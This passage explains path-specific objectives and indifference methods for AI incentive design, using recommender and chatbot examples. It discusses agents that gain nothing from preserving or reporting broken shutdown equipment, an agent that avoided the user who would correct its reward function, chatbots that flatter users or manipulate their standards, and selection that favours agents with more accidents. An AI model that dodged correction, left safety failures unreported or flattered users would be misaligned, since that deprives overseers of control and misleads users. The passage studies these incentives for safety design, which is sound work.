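An arrow into the utility's mechanism is a warning that the agent may gain from its own influence, but not proof. For example, a PSO with a policy baseline scores the recommender using the opinions people would have had under a trusted recommender. Those opinions also depend on how content changes people, so the resulting policy would respond if people became more impressionable, even though the recommender would get no credit for changes it caused itself. To tell whether the agent gains from its own influence, an analyst has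 to find out whose influence the predictor has learned from and whether the recommender gets credit for repeating it.

### No reason to protect the feedback

Suppose a bug starts recording some thumbs-down clicks as thumbs-up. A chatbot with a PSO that covers its later parameters has no reason to cause such a bug. It also has no reason to report one, because the calculation uses the default parameters whether or not the ratings are correct.

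Indifference methods are designs that make an agent unconcerned about some event, such as a shutdown or a change to its reward function. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes them as changes to an agent's rewards that, for example, stop it from manipulating the probability of an event or make it act as if the event were impossible. One method gives the agent extra reward as compensation. If an agent expects a reward of 10 from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, it gets an extra 6 when someone tells it to shut down, so it gains nothing by preventing the instruction.

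Such an agent also loses nothing if the shutdown button stops working. Carey notes that it may have no incentive to preserve equipment used only for shutdown. By contrast, Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that an agent that accepts correction should repair broken safety measures, or at least tell its programmers about them.

Carey proves that an agent will not harm its human overseer on average if it obeys shutdown requests, can always shut down without causing a loss, and ensures that the overseer requests a shutdown whenever that would be better than letting it continue. Indifference does not ensure the last condition, which may require the agent to keep the overseer informed. Similarly, users need to know whether a chatbot's reply was accurate to rate it properly, but a chatbot that is indifferent to what its successor learns gains nothing from how telling them would affect its successor.

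An indifferent agent will also take advantage of damage that has already happened, like the agent that took the short path once the person was in the river. If another product has made users easy to please with flattery, a chatbot whose PSO treats users' standards as delicate will still flatter them, because the PSO only removes the benefit of lowering those standards.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what has changed and whether someone else can correct it. If a user has taken up a new hobby, the designers want the recommender to adapt. If a bug has corrupted the ratings, adapting is harmful, but engineers may be able to find and fix the bug. The best argument for leaving this to the engineers is that an agent with a reason to protect its feedback has to decide what counts as corruption. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent with an incentive to preserve its reward function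 avoided the user who would have corrected it.

Carey recommends a PSO if the worry is that the agent will deliberately manipulate a variable, and an impact measure if the designers can specify how the variable should behave and want the agent to defend it against everyone. Carey's example of such defense is a recommender that suppresses material from political activists who are trying to make users more extreme. For a chatbot, a system could enforce "the log should match the buttons users pressed" but not "users should have good standards", and a chatbot told to enforce the second would have a reason to manipulate people.

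Indifference is harder to accept when the agent's own accidents cause the damage. In the ice-cream example, the agent that sometimes pushed the person by mistake earned more on average than the one that never did. A developer who chose between them by their actual rewards would keep the one that had accidents. Repeating this selection could favour agents that have more accidents, even though every agent was trained with a PSO.

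### From optimal policies to trained models

The incentive theorems apply to policies that are optimal for the training objective, and a trained model's policy may not be optimal. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour that assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Everitt and colleagues list other influences on behaviour, including limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm.

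Suppose a developer first trains the assistant on its ordinary total reward, so that it learns to flatter, and then switches to the PSO. Flattery now scores 0.2 less than a plain reply, so further training can correct it. If the two replies scored the same, training would not discourage flattery, and the habit could persist. The model might also have learned a more general tendency to seek a lenient successor, which could reappear in conversations unlike those in the second round of training. The missing path in the cut graph guarantees only that this tendency earns no extra score.

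Farquhar and colleagues present PSOs as a complement to better reward functions, because the method deals only with the delicate part of the environment. The assistant needs both kinds of work. If the immediate scoring wrongly favours flattery, a PSO won't correct it, and if the developer corrects the scoring without using a PSO, the assistant still flatters for the sake of what follows. With a plain default and accurate estimates, only one of the four combinations leads to a plain reply:

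| Immediate scoring | Objective | Plain reply | Flattering reply | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours plain | Total reward | 1.5 | 1.8 | Flattering |
| Favours plain | PSO | 1.5 | 1.3 | Plain |
| Favours flattery | Total reward | 1.3 | 2.0 | Flattering |
| Favours flattery | PSO | 1.3 | 1.5 | Flattering |
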